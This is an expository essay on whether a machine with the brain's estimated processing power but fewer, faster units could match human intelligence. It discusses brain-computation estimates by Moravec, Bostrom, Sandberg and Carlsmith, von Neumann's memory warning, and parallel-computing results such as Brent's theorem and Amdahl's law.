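# Would a robot brain with human-level processing power but less parallelism match human intelligence?

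## What equal processing power with less parallelism means

The human brain processes information with a vast number of slow units that work at the same time. A digital computer has far fewer units, but each is millions of times faster. A few fast units can perform as many operations per second as a large number of slow ones, so engineers could in principle give a robot a computer with the same total processing power as a brain but much less parallelism. The computer would do fewer things at once and more of them in succession.

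The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 2012 foreword to von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), points out that a machine that handles one bit at a time can compute anything that any other computer can. But a robot has to act in time and with the memory it carries, and people disagree about whether a serial or a parallel design is better under those limits. In the exchange that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described the brain as "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", a limit that does not apply to robots with fast serial processors, which do one thing after another. By contrast, Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018) credits massive parallelism with lifting the brain's performance above that of AI. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, objected to Moravec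 that the right structure is necessary as well as speed.

### Work, depth and the movement of data

Raw processing power, or throughput, is the total number of basic operations a system performs per second. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses this measure to estimate when computers would have "sufficient raw power to match a human intellect". The usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides numbers stored as digits and an exponent.

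A lane is a unit that can carry out operations at the same time as other units. Throughput is the number of lanes multiplied by the speed of each. A machine with the same throughput as a brain but less parallelism must therefore have fewer, faster lanes. If it has a tenth as many lanes, each must be ten times as fast.

Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2019), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, measure a computation by its work, the total number of operations, and its depth, the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions whatever the procedure. Keeping a running total puts all the additions in one chain, so the depth is 1,023. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the 512 results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds, so the depth is ten. The depth therefore depends on the procedure, even when the numbers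 are the same. The time a machine takes depends on both work and depth, and Blelloch and colleagues give a formula for the relation.

Latency is the delay between requesting something, such as a number in memory, and getting it. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a machine can move between its memory and its processing units. A memory can have good bandwidth but poor latency. The magnetic drums that von Neumann described as computer memory took between 3 and 24 milliseconds to turn once and could deliver up to 2,000 words of data per turn. This worked well for a program that read all those words in order, but a program that needed one word before it could determine which to fetch next might spend most of a turn waiting each time.

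A throughput figure doesn't measure how well a machine stores information or moves it around. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) warns that processing units sit idle if a machine cannot store the information it needs or get it to the right place fast enough. He therefore assumes adequate memory and communication, and adds that his FLOP/s figures don't show which actual computers would be sufficient. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) instead compares brains and computers by "traversed edges per second", which measures how fast information moves within a system, because communication can slow a big computer down however fast it does arithmetic.

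### Two machines with the same throughput

A pair of imaginary machines makes the comparison easier to follow.

| | Lanes | Operations per second in each lane | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-lane machine | 10^12 (a trillion) | 100 | 10^14 per second |
| Few-lane machine | 10^5 (a hundred thousand) | 10^9 (a billion) | 10^14 per second |

The many-lane machine resembles a brain and the few-lane machine resembles a computer, but both are illustrations. The figure of 10^12 lanes matches neither the brain's neurons, which Nautilus puts at about 100 billion, nor its connections, which number on the order of 100 trillion. There is also no agreed unit to count. Von Neumann started with neurons, but observed that if a nerve cell responds to particular combinations of inputs, one should presumably count synapses, the junctions between cells. He thought this might raise the total by a factor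 of 10 to 100.

The speeds are more realistic. In their 2000 foreword to the second edition of von Neumann's book, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that a neuron runs at no more than roughly 100 cycles per second and the newest desktop computers at almost a billion, a ratio of about ten million. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998) also gives 10^14 as the total needed to match overall human behaviour.

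In a hundredth of a second, both machines carry out 10^12 operations. The many-lane machine performs them all at once, so none of them can use the result of another. The few-lane machine performs them in ten million successive rounds of 100,000, and any round can use what earlier rounds produced. "Less parallelism" always means less than the brain has, and the few-lane machine is still a parallel computer, by most standards a large one. Real supercomputers have been moving toward large-scale parallelism for decades. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene would get its power from massive parallelism, not from dramatically faster processors.

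A machine has reached hardware parity when its throughput equals an estimate of the brain's. If 10^14 is the right estimate, both machines have reached parity. The sufficiency assumption is that hardware parity is enough for equal capability, given suitable software. Under this assumption, the two machines are interchangeable, because only their throughput, shown in the last column of the table, matters.

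### Von Neumann's warning

John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers still follow, had already considered this kind of trade-off and was skeptical of it. Yale invited him to lecture on the computer and the brain in the spring of 1956, but he was too ill to deliver the lectures, and the unfinished manuscript was published in May 1958, after his death, according to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. His component figures date from the vacuum-tube age and some are long out of date, but his reasoning has lasted better.

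He first compared speed. After firing, a neuron needs about 15 thousandths of a second before it can respond normally again. The vacuum tubes and transistors of his day recovered within a millionth of a second, making them 10^4 to 10^5 times faster. But neurons were smaller and used less energy, by factors of 10^8 to 10^9. Dividing the neurons' size advantage by their speed disadvantage, he estimated that they could perform about 10^4 times as many actions as artificial components of the same total size in the same time.

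He concluded from the same figures that natural components suit machines with more but slower organs (his word for working parts), while artificial components suit machines with fewer but faster ones. An efficient brain will therefore tend to take in and process as many items as possible at once, while an efficient computer will tend to process them one after another.

He then qualified his calculation, writing that parallel and serial operation are "not unrestrictedly substitutable for each other". They would have to be for a single "figure of merit" to rank the two kinds of machine. Forecasters who multiply the number of parallel units by their speed and compare the totals also treat parallel and serial operation as interchangeable.

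His first reason was that some operations use the results of others, so they can't begin until those have finished. A serial procedure of that sort may be impossible to run in parallel, or someone may first have to reorganise the whole method, as in the change from a running total to adding in pairs. His second reason was that a machine working through a parallel procedure in sequence must store the results of earlier operations while it performs later ones, which "will almost always create new memory requirements". He expected artificial machines to have systematically more severe memory needs than natural ones.

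Of these two reasons, only the need for storage counts against the robot, which has few lanes. Having to wait for earlier results is a handicap for the machine with many slow lanes, which takes ten seconds to run a chain of a thousand dependent steps that the few-lane machine finishes in a millionth of a second. To see the storage problem, suppose each lane of the many-lane machine holds one number and updates it a hundred times a second. The few-lane machine can do that arithmetic in the same time, but it has to keep a trillion numbers in memory and move every one of them to a lane and back each hundredth of a second. Its memory bandwidth may be far too low for this, even though its throughput is sufficient by construction.

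Readers of von Neumann disagree about how much of the brain's speed he attributed to parallelism. The Churchlands conclude in their foreword to his book that the brain escapes being a "computational tortoise" because it is a massively parallel *analog* machine, one that works with continuous quantities instead of digits. *Von Neumann on the brain*, an online commentary, disagrees with the emphasis on analog processing. It finds no strong statement in the book that analog processing makes the brain faster, and interprets von Neumann as crediting the parallel structure.

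### Three meanings of "match"

The word "match" is also ambiguous, because what hardware can do depends on its software. Carlsmith thinks certain throughputs are probably enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. The effect of less parallelism also depends on the software.

The best possible software for the robot, whether or not anybody ever writes it, need not imitate human thinking. As Carlsmith says, the most efficient ways of performing a task may not resemble the brain's. A reader commenting on the online essay *Brain Efficiency* imagines an image-processing method that needs far fewer operations than the usual ones but takes, say, 1,000 sequential steps per image. At 100 steps a second, a brain would need ten seconds per image, which is too slow to be useful to an animal, whereas a fast processor could finish before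 the next video frame arrived. Nobody knows whether such a method exists for vision, or for planning or reasoning. Still, the possibility shows that giving up parallelism for speed can have a benefit, because faster sequential steps make some procedures practical that would be too slow in a brain.

A less parallel machine could also try to match a person by simulating the brain, but it would then lose the freedom to look for a better method. It would have to reproduce the work of billions of neurons that each manage perhaps a hundred steps a second, and its ability to run long sequences of steps quickly would add nothing to what the simulation can do. Kurzweil thinks the speed advantage of computers makes it possible to simulate the brain's parallelism. Bostrom expected brain simulations to be relatively easy to divide among many processors, but that is less help to a machine with few of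 them. Such a machine faces the difficulty von Neumann identified, which is storing all the intermediate values and moving them in time. In Brooks and Bray's *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, the biologist Dennis Bray recommends circuits of copper and silicon for building ever more intelligent and dexterous machines, but he thinks reproducing the human brain will take other materials and different designs.

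Forecasters mostly need a third version of the question, about software that people can actually find or train. Training means adjusting a system automatically on examples until it performs well, and it takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Either example machine would need about 28 hours for that training with every lane busy. But keeping every lane busy is hard because each correction during training starts from the network that the previous correction produced, which gives training depth as well as work.

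The arrangement of the hardware also affects which programs people write. Moravec told Hanson that during a sabbatical in 1992 at Thinking Machines, he tried to run a robot-mapping program on the company's Connection Machine CM-2, which had 4,096 small processors. He fitted the program to the machine in half a dozen ways, but because of communication delays between processors, he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second, only twice the speed of his desktop computer. He said other users had the same experience, and the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. Parallelism was a burden in that case, but it need not be for every kind of program. Moravec thought the machine was very good for calculations that fit its grid of processors.

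Some of the disagreement in the 1998 exchange comes from this ambiguity. When Moravec wrote that slow components limit the possible solutions, he was comparing the methods open to a brain with those open to a robot. Duch's list of unsolved problems, which includes representing complex knowledge and creating huge stores of common sense, is about what programmers had managed to build. Both could be right, because a fast machine with less parallelism might be able to use better methods than any brain can, and its builders might still not find them.

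## Estimates of the brain's processing power and the assumption behind them

Judging whether a machine matches the brain's processing power requires an estimate of that power. Published figures run from about 10^12 operations per second to 10^21 and beyond, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count the instructions a computer needs to do the same job as a piece of brain tissue. Others count the signals that pass between nerve cells and assign a certain number of operations to each. The choice matters for a robot with less parallelism than a brain, because a count of computer instructions can already include those needed to do parallel work in sequence.

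### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it well, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do similar work. The human retina has about 100 million neurons and sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, such as a difference in brightness across the patch or a change over time. Moravec treats these signals as a million detections of edges and motion, repeated about ten times a second.

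A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. The rest of the estimate is multiplication:

- 100 instructions × 1 million detections = 10^8 instructions per image.
- 10^8 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), for the retina.
- 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second for the brain, which Moravec takes to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

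The figure of 100 instructions is the number a computer needs to do the job. In the retina, cells all over the image work at the same time. A program on a single processor has to process the patches one after another, and it uses instructions to fetch brightness values as well as to compare them. The calculation therefore already includes the work of replacing the retina's parallelism with speed. One lane of the few-lane machine, at 10^9 operations per second, could do the work of a whole retina, while the many-lane machine would need ten million lanes.

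For the rest of the brain, Moravec had no such programs to compare. Multiplying by 100,000 assumes that a computer could do the job of every other retina-sized piece of brain with the same 10^9 instructions per second. The few-lane machine happens to have 100,000 lanes, one for each piece. But the pieces also depend on each other's results, and the retina is a poor guide to how much work that exchange would take, because its job breaks up into small patches of an image.

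Anders Sandberg made a similar point in his comment on Moravec's paper, which appeared alongside Hanson's. He described the retina as a highly optimised structure that has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, appears to be a dense three-dimensional network and could have much more computing power. Moravec accepted that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He thought his estimate of 10^14 could be too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. Transparency may instead have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use, which would make it too low.

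They also disagreed about how to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this is a mistake, because a smaller multiplier gives a smaller total, between 10^12 and 10^13. Moravec defended comparing volumes, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, with the same amount of material and energy.

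Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two about equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If it was one part in 3,000, the match would imply that the brain is a hundred times as powerful as Moravec estimated.

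Estimates from other parts of the brain are more useful as checks. Carlsmith lists two that Kurzweil published in 2005. One is 10^14 calculations per second, from work on how the auditory system locates sounds. The other is 10^15, from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which is important for controlling movement. These support Moravec's order of magnitude, though they also come from relatively specialised functions. Carlsmith gives less weight to estimates of this kind. He is unsure how much computation it takes to replicate the retina fully, and some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers.

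### Counting signals between neurons

Sandberg also made an estimate that didn't use the retina. He assumed that the 30 billion cells of the cortex are organised into columns of around 100 neurons each, which gives on the order of 10^8 columns. If each column connects to about 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links between columns. At 100 spikes (electrical pulses) per second on each link, this makes 10^16 events per second. At one instruction per event, which he thought reasonable on dedicated hardware, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

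Bostrom made a similar count for single neurons. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and gave the result as 10^17 operations per second. He considered this close to an upper bound because the brain appears to be highly redundant, and large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. He used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower bound. He saw no reason to think the retina is more redundant than the cortex, and he expected evolution to have optimised a basic task like finding edges at least as thoroughly as higher thought.

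The two ends of Bostrom's range require different kinds of software. At 10^17, a programmer could simulate every neuron individually. At 10^14, each neuron gets only 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, because a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. His estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole. Bostrom thought such programs plausible, but warned that engineers might not be able to write them until they had built a whole brain the slower way.

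Part of the gap between the two numbers comes from an outdated firing rate. Carlsmith considers an average of 100 spikes per second too high and uses 0.1 to 1. One reason he cites is a calculation by Lennie (2003) that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At one signal per second, Bostrom's multiplication gives 2.5 × 10^15, and at 0.1 it gives 2.5 × 10^14, close to Moravec's figure. Sandberg's count is harder to correct, because a column of 100 neurons that each fire once a second can still produce 100 spikes a second together.

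Moravec's main objection to Sandberg's method was more general: a system's structure can make a huge difference to how much useful computation comes out of a given number of switching events. "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it", he wrote. Carlsmith gives an example that supports him. The V100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Somebody who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip's actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of about 200,000. The example shows that counting parts can give a badly wrong estimate when nobody knows which parts correspond to a useful step, though it doesn't prove that counts of synaptic events are too high by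 any such factor.

Moravec's remark that fast serial processors free robots from the brain's limits comes from the same reply. He thought that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much superior to neural networks for robots, but left the argument to a forthcoming book. If he was right, a count of neural events would still matter to anyone who wants to simulate a brain, but it would be a poor guide to what an intelligent robot needs, because the robot would not have to copy the brain's method.

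### Grobstein's objection

The professor Paul Grobstein made the most direct argument against swapping parallelism for speed in the discussion under jrohwer's *Potential for computers to be as intelligent as humans*, an online post about Moravec's paper by a student in a university class. He objected that the brain is a parallel network with very organised connections, so a serial device would have to match the brain's instruction rate and also simulate the effects of its architecture. He knew of no way to guess how many more MIPS this would take, but he was sure it would be substantially more.

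Grobstein also made his own estimate, "for fun", by assuming that each of 10^12 neurons performs a million instructions per second. He wrote the product as 10^18 MIPS, but it is 10^18 instructions per second, or 10^12 MIPS, which is 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. Both inputs are also high. With the 10^11 neurons that the other authors use and Moravec's maximum of 1,000 pulses per second for each, the same multiplication gives 10^14 per second.

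Grobstein's argument about architecture doesn't depend on these numbers, but it fails against the retina calculation. A robot vision program only has to find the same edges and motion as the retina, without simulating its wiring, and Moravec's 100 instructions cover everything the program does to find them. Grobstein even helped Moravec's case later. When jrohwer replied that most neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate, Grobstein pointed out that a lot of signalling in the brain involves no spikes, and that only one of the retina's five types of cell produces them. Counting spikes would miss the work of the other four types, but Moravec's method includes it because it starts from what the whole retina achieves. Moravec made the same point to another commenter, Paul Hughes, who thought that structures inside neurons might do a great deal of additional computing.

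The objection does apply to Moravec's multiplication by 100,000. If connections elsewhere in the brain do something that has no efficient equivalent on a computer, matching a retina-sized piece of cortex could take far more than 10^9 instructions per second. Moravec had no evidence to rule this out.

Estimates that count neural events are more likely to understate the work an ordinary processor would have to do. Sandberg allows one instruction per event, which covers little besides the arithmetic. To simulate a spike, the processor also has to find out where the signal goes, fetch the connection's strength and the receiving unit's running total, and store the new total. If that takes ten instructions instead of one, Sandberg's 10^16 becomes 10^17. Simulating one architecture on another does add work, as Grobstein said, but the added work is a fixed amount per event. Handling the brain's events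 in sequence doesn't increase their number, and the count already includes all the neurons that were working at once. The larger difficulty may be the time spent waiting for memory, which instruction counts don't measure.

Grobstein thought artificial neural networks could almost certainly achieve all the brain's properties in principle. He doubted whether a serial computer could simulate those properties and whether anybody could write the software.

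### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the most thorough review of the evidence, which considers four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling processes, as Sandberg and Bostrom did. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, as Moravec did. The limit method uses the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, it can perform at most around 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second, according to one calculation Carlsmith cites. The fourth method, which he covered only briefly, starts from how much information the brain can move.

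Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. The simplest model uses one floating-point operation (FLOP) per spike, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 operations per spike, which allows for the rise and fall of a spike's effect and for other complications. The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

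He then adds the cost of determining when each neuron fires, which depends heavily on how much detail the model includes:

| Model of the neuron | Operations for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 every millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10^17 |
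| Deep neural network that imitates a detailed simulation of one neuron | 10^7 every millisecond | about 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations already include more detail than a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks, so his range goes no higher than 10^17. His estimate for learning covers a similar range. He guessed that other kinds of signalling, including slow chemical messengers and signalling by non-neuronal cells, would add little. This was mainly because he had the impression that computational neuroscientists generally treat ordinary signalling between neurons as the brain's primary way of processing information.

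Several of these choices could be wrong. Carlsmith counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a model instead had to update every synapse each millisecond, the estimate would start at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The deep network in the last row, which Beniaguev and colleagues described in 2020, is some evidence that single neurons do much more than the simple models allow. However, recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so modeling neurons in groups might take far less computation than modeling each cell. Carlsmith found the reasons for lower numbers stronger overall.

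Carlsmith concludes that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance of tasks. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

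The estimates also give an amount of processing power that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Calculating how many bricks would do the same job as the steel gives a sufficient number, but a better design might need far fewer. A robot with less throughput than any of these estimates could therefore, in principle, still match a person.

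### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent publications haven't narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and settles on 10^16, but acknowledges that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". The estimate depends on which neural events one counts as operations, and counting the slower chemical processes raises it by orders of magnitude.

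*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 6.24 × 10^18 by a second calculation that uses storage capacity. The lower range assumes that each of 86 billion neurons requires 1,000 to 10,000 operations, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, which is the maximum rate the neuron's recovery time allows. If a neuron needed those operations only when it fired, at Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 times a second, the total would fall to between about 10^13 and 10^15. The higher estimate therefore mostly reflects the choice to count operations as if every neuron always fired at its maximum rate, and it gives little reason to revise Carlsmith's range.

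Simulating the brain in biological detail could take far more computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 if their chemistry is included. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers have not yet resolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Until they do, better hardware measurements won't settle how much computation a simulated brain requires.

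### From an estimate to the sufficiency assumption

Even a correct estimate of the brain's processing power wouldn't establish that matching it is enough to match human intelligence. Moravec came close to treating hardware as the whole problem, and called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". Hanson objected that the fields where progress had followed computer speed, such as chess and image analysis, were ones many AI researchers had avoided because they expected speed to be the limit there. He said they had instead chosen fields they thought depended on how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and takes enormous computing power as well as accumulated knowledge. He also conceded that if researchers suddenly received 10^14 operations per second, other bottlenecks would appear. He was therefore claiming that computer power was holding AI back in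 1998, which is different from claiming that a machine with the brain's processing power would be as capable as a person.

The sufficiency assumption supposes that the machine has suitable software. For a machine with less parallelism, Carlsmith's idealisation about memory and communication matters more. He assumes enough of both to use all the FLOP/s without significant overheads, so no processing unit has to wait for data. He excludes only extreme cases, such as a memory so large that the machine could look up every answer instead of computing it.

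Keeping every lane busy also requires that work is always ready, which a long chain of dependent steps prevents. The idealisation therefore hides the few-lane machine's trouble with moving data and the many-lane machine's trouble with long chains.

Carlsmith says that his estimates don't depend on any similarity between the architectures of brains and computers. In a note, he lists general differences between them, including the brain's parallelism, its lack of a standard clock, and its analog and noisy signals. He assumes only that some number of FLOP/s can perform the brain's tasks. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a parallel brain has no meaningful equivalent in FLOP/s, but it doesn't show that two machines with the same FLOP/s are equally good, because the differences between them lie mostly in the resources he assumes to be adequate. Zanichelli and colleagues report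 that two of these resources, memory capacity and the bandwidth of the connections between processors, have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain.

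## What the theory of computation says about replacing parallel units with faster ones

The theory of parallel computation usually assumes, as Carlsmith's estimates do, that no processing unit ever has to wait for data. Under that assumption, mathematicians can prove what a machine gains or loses by having fewer but faster units. The results favour the machine with fewer, faster units, but they leave out the memory problem that von Neumann expected to be its greatest difficulty.

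### Taking the units in turn

A serial machine can do the work of a parallel one by handling its units one at a time. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell in a grid is either alive or dead, and all the cells change at the same moment. Each cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours. A program on a single processor can calculate the cells' next states in turn and write them on a second grid, which replaces the first when every cell is done. The resulting pattern is the same one that parallel cells would have produced. The program needs the second grid because changing a cell too early would lead to errors in calculating its neighbours' next states. Von Neumann said that a serial version of a parallel procedure would require extra memory of this kind.

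The logician Robin Gandy studied how far this kind of imitation extends, using as his standard the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. According to *Physical computation*, Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can compute whatever any discrete, deterministic, mechanical device can calculate. A discrete device moves in separate steps, and a deterministic one always does the same thing from the same starting point. Szabo notes in *Human and Machine Computation* that Gandy wanted his analysis to include parallel computation and showed that the Game of Life meets his conditions.

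Gandy's result is about which problems a machine can solve if it has unlimited time and memory. A single processor that imitates 10^12 units needs at least 10^12 steps for each step the units take together. If it ran at 100 steps a second, as the units do, it would take about 317 years to reproduce a hundredth of a second of their activity. A robot that slow could not match a person at noticing a falling cup, whatever it could compute in principle. The philosopher Thagard (1987), in *Reply to Krellenstein on Parallel Computation*, accepted that serial and parallel machines are plausibly equivalent in principle, but thought the equivalence fails for real problems.

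The imitation argument also shows that a thousand processors can be at most a thousand times as fast as one of them, because one processor could imitate all thousand by taking a thousand times as many steps. A single processor that runs a thousand times as fast would therefore do at least as well as the thousand.

### Brent's theorem

Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved the standard result on how long a computation takes with a limited number of processors. It is a lemma in that paper but is now usually called Brent's theorem. If a computation needs q operations in total and would take t steps with unlimited processors, then p processors can finish it in at most t + (q − t)/p steps.

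The proof uses the same idea of taking units in turn. The operations within one step don't depend on each other, so p processors can do them in batches of p. For example, 100 processors need three rounds for a step with 250 operations, and half of them are idle in the last round. Each step wastes less than one round, so the t steps take at most q/p rounds plus slightly less than one extra round per step.

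Let W stand for the work, D for the depth, P for the number of lanes and f for the operations per second in each lane. The theorem then gives an upper limit on the time in seconds:

time ≤ W/(Pf) + D/f

The first term is the work divided by the machine's throughput. The second is the time one lane would need for the longest chain of dependent operations. No machine can finish in less time than the larger term, because it can't exceed its throughput or begin an operation in the chain before the previous one has ended. The sum of the two terms is at most twice the larger, so these limits determine the running time to within a factor of two.

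Two machines with the same throughput have the same Pf, so the first term is the same for both. The second term is smaller for the machine with faster lanes. This suggests that fewer, faster lanes are better, but doesn't quite prove it, because each machine's actual time could lie anywhere between its limits.

The operations in one tick of the many-lane machine don't depend on each other, so the few-lane machine can perform them in any order and still finish within the same hundredth of a second. It can therefore keep up with the many-lane machine tick by tick, which means it can do anything in half a second that the many-lane machine can, by the same method if necessary.

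The many-lane machine can't always simulate the few-lane machine without losing speed. If each of the few-lane machine's rounds depends on the one before, the many-lane machine is ten million times slower, because it needs a hundredth of a second for a round that the few-lane machine finishes in a nanosecond.

In this model, the ideal machine would be a single lane running at 10^14 operations per second. Nobody knows how to build one, and *Parallel Computers and Parallel Algorithms*, the abstract of a later lecture by Brent, lists physical constraints on serial computation among the reasons for using parallel computers. The theorem compares machines whose lane speeds are known and doesn't show how to make lanes faster.

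### The two machines on a shallow task and a deep one

Suppose two tasks each take 10^13 operations and differ only in depth. Both machines have a throughput of 10^14 operations per second, so the work alone would take either machine 0.1 seconds per task.

| Depth of the task | Many-lane machine | Few-lane machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.5 to 0.6 seconds | about 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000,000 steps | at least 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes) | about 0.1 seconds |

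On the shallow task, the many-lane machine takes half a second to finish the chain, which is 50 ticks of a hundredth of a second each. The few-lane machine finishes the same chain in 50 billionths of a second. It takes only a thousandth of a second to finish the chain of a million steps, so its total time hardly changes between the two tasks.

The many-lane machine is slower on the shallow task because the task has too few operations per step to fill its lanes. With 10^13 operations spread over 50 steps, an average step has 2 × 10^11 operations, enough for only a fifth of the lanes. Waiting for the chain takes as long as the arithmetic when the depth equals the number of operations divided by the number of lanes. For this amount of work, that depth is 10 steps on the many-lane machine and 100 million on the few-lane machine. A chain of a billion steps would slow the few-lane machine too,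 to just over a second, but the many-lane machine would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months.

Equal throughput therefore leads to roughly equal times only when a task has very many operations that can run in parallel and very few sequential steps. For all other tasks, the sufficiency assumption overstates what a machine with slow units can do, even with the best possible memory. If the brain's 10^14 or 10^15 operations per second come from slow units, a machine with the same total but faster units has an advantage that the total doesn't reflect.

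### When adding lanes stops helping

Amdahl's law describes the same limit for programs that are partly parallel. An online encyclopedia article, *Parallel computing*, gives it as an upper bound on how much faster a single program can become, set by the fraction of time for which it can use parallelism. If a fraction s of the operations have to run one after another and the rest divide perfectly among N lanes, the program runs faster than it would on one such lane by a factor of:

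1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This factor can't exceed 1/s, however large N becomes, so a program that is 1% serial can never run more than 100 times as fast as it does on one lane.

Even much smaller serial fractions limit a machine with a trillion lanes. Suppose one operation in a million has to run in sequence. The many-lane machine can then run at most a million times faster than one of its lanes alone. In a task of 10^13 operations, the serial part is 10 million operations, which take it about 28 hours. The few-lane machine completes that part in a hundredth of a second. Its speed-up is about 91,000 out of a possible 100,000, so it loses only about 9% of its capacity.

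Amdahl's law applies to a particular program, and a better program may have a smaller serial part. The law also assumes a fixed task, but people often use a larger machine for a larger task, such as a more detailed weather forecast, in which the serial part may be a smaller share of the work.

Some calculations that look completely serial have a parallel version. One example is finding the balance of a savings account whose interest rate and deposit change every month. Each month's balance is the previous balance multiplied by a growth factor, plus a deposit. Over 500,000 months this takes a million operations, each of which appears to need the result of the one before. Done one at a time, at 100 steps a second, they would take 10,000 seconds.

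The method in Brent's paper avoids most of the waiting. The balance at the end of a year is the opening balance multiplied by some A, plus some B. A processor can calculate A and B for one year without knowing the opening balance, while other processors do the same for other years. Pairs of neighbouring years then combine into two-year stretches, pairs of those into four-year stretches, and so on. For expressions of n values that contain only additions and multiplications, Brent gives a maximum of 4 log₂ n + 2(n − 1)/p steps on p processors. With about a million values, the many-lane machine needs around 80 steps, which take 0.8 seconds instead of 10,000. The few-lane machine needs about 100 steps, which take a ten-millionth of a second.

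Brent's general method for reorganising calculations this way, which also handles division, can use about ten times as many operations as the direct calculation. It may also be less accurate, because the rearranged steps can magnify the errors computers make when they round numbers. Brent showed that the version without division avoids this problem, but in 1974 he did not know whether any equally fast method avoids it for expressions with division.

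### Problems that may have no shallow solution

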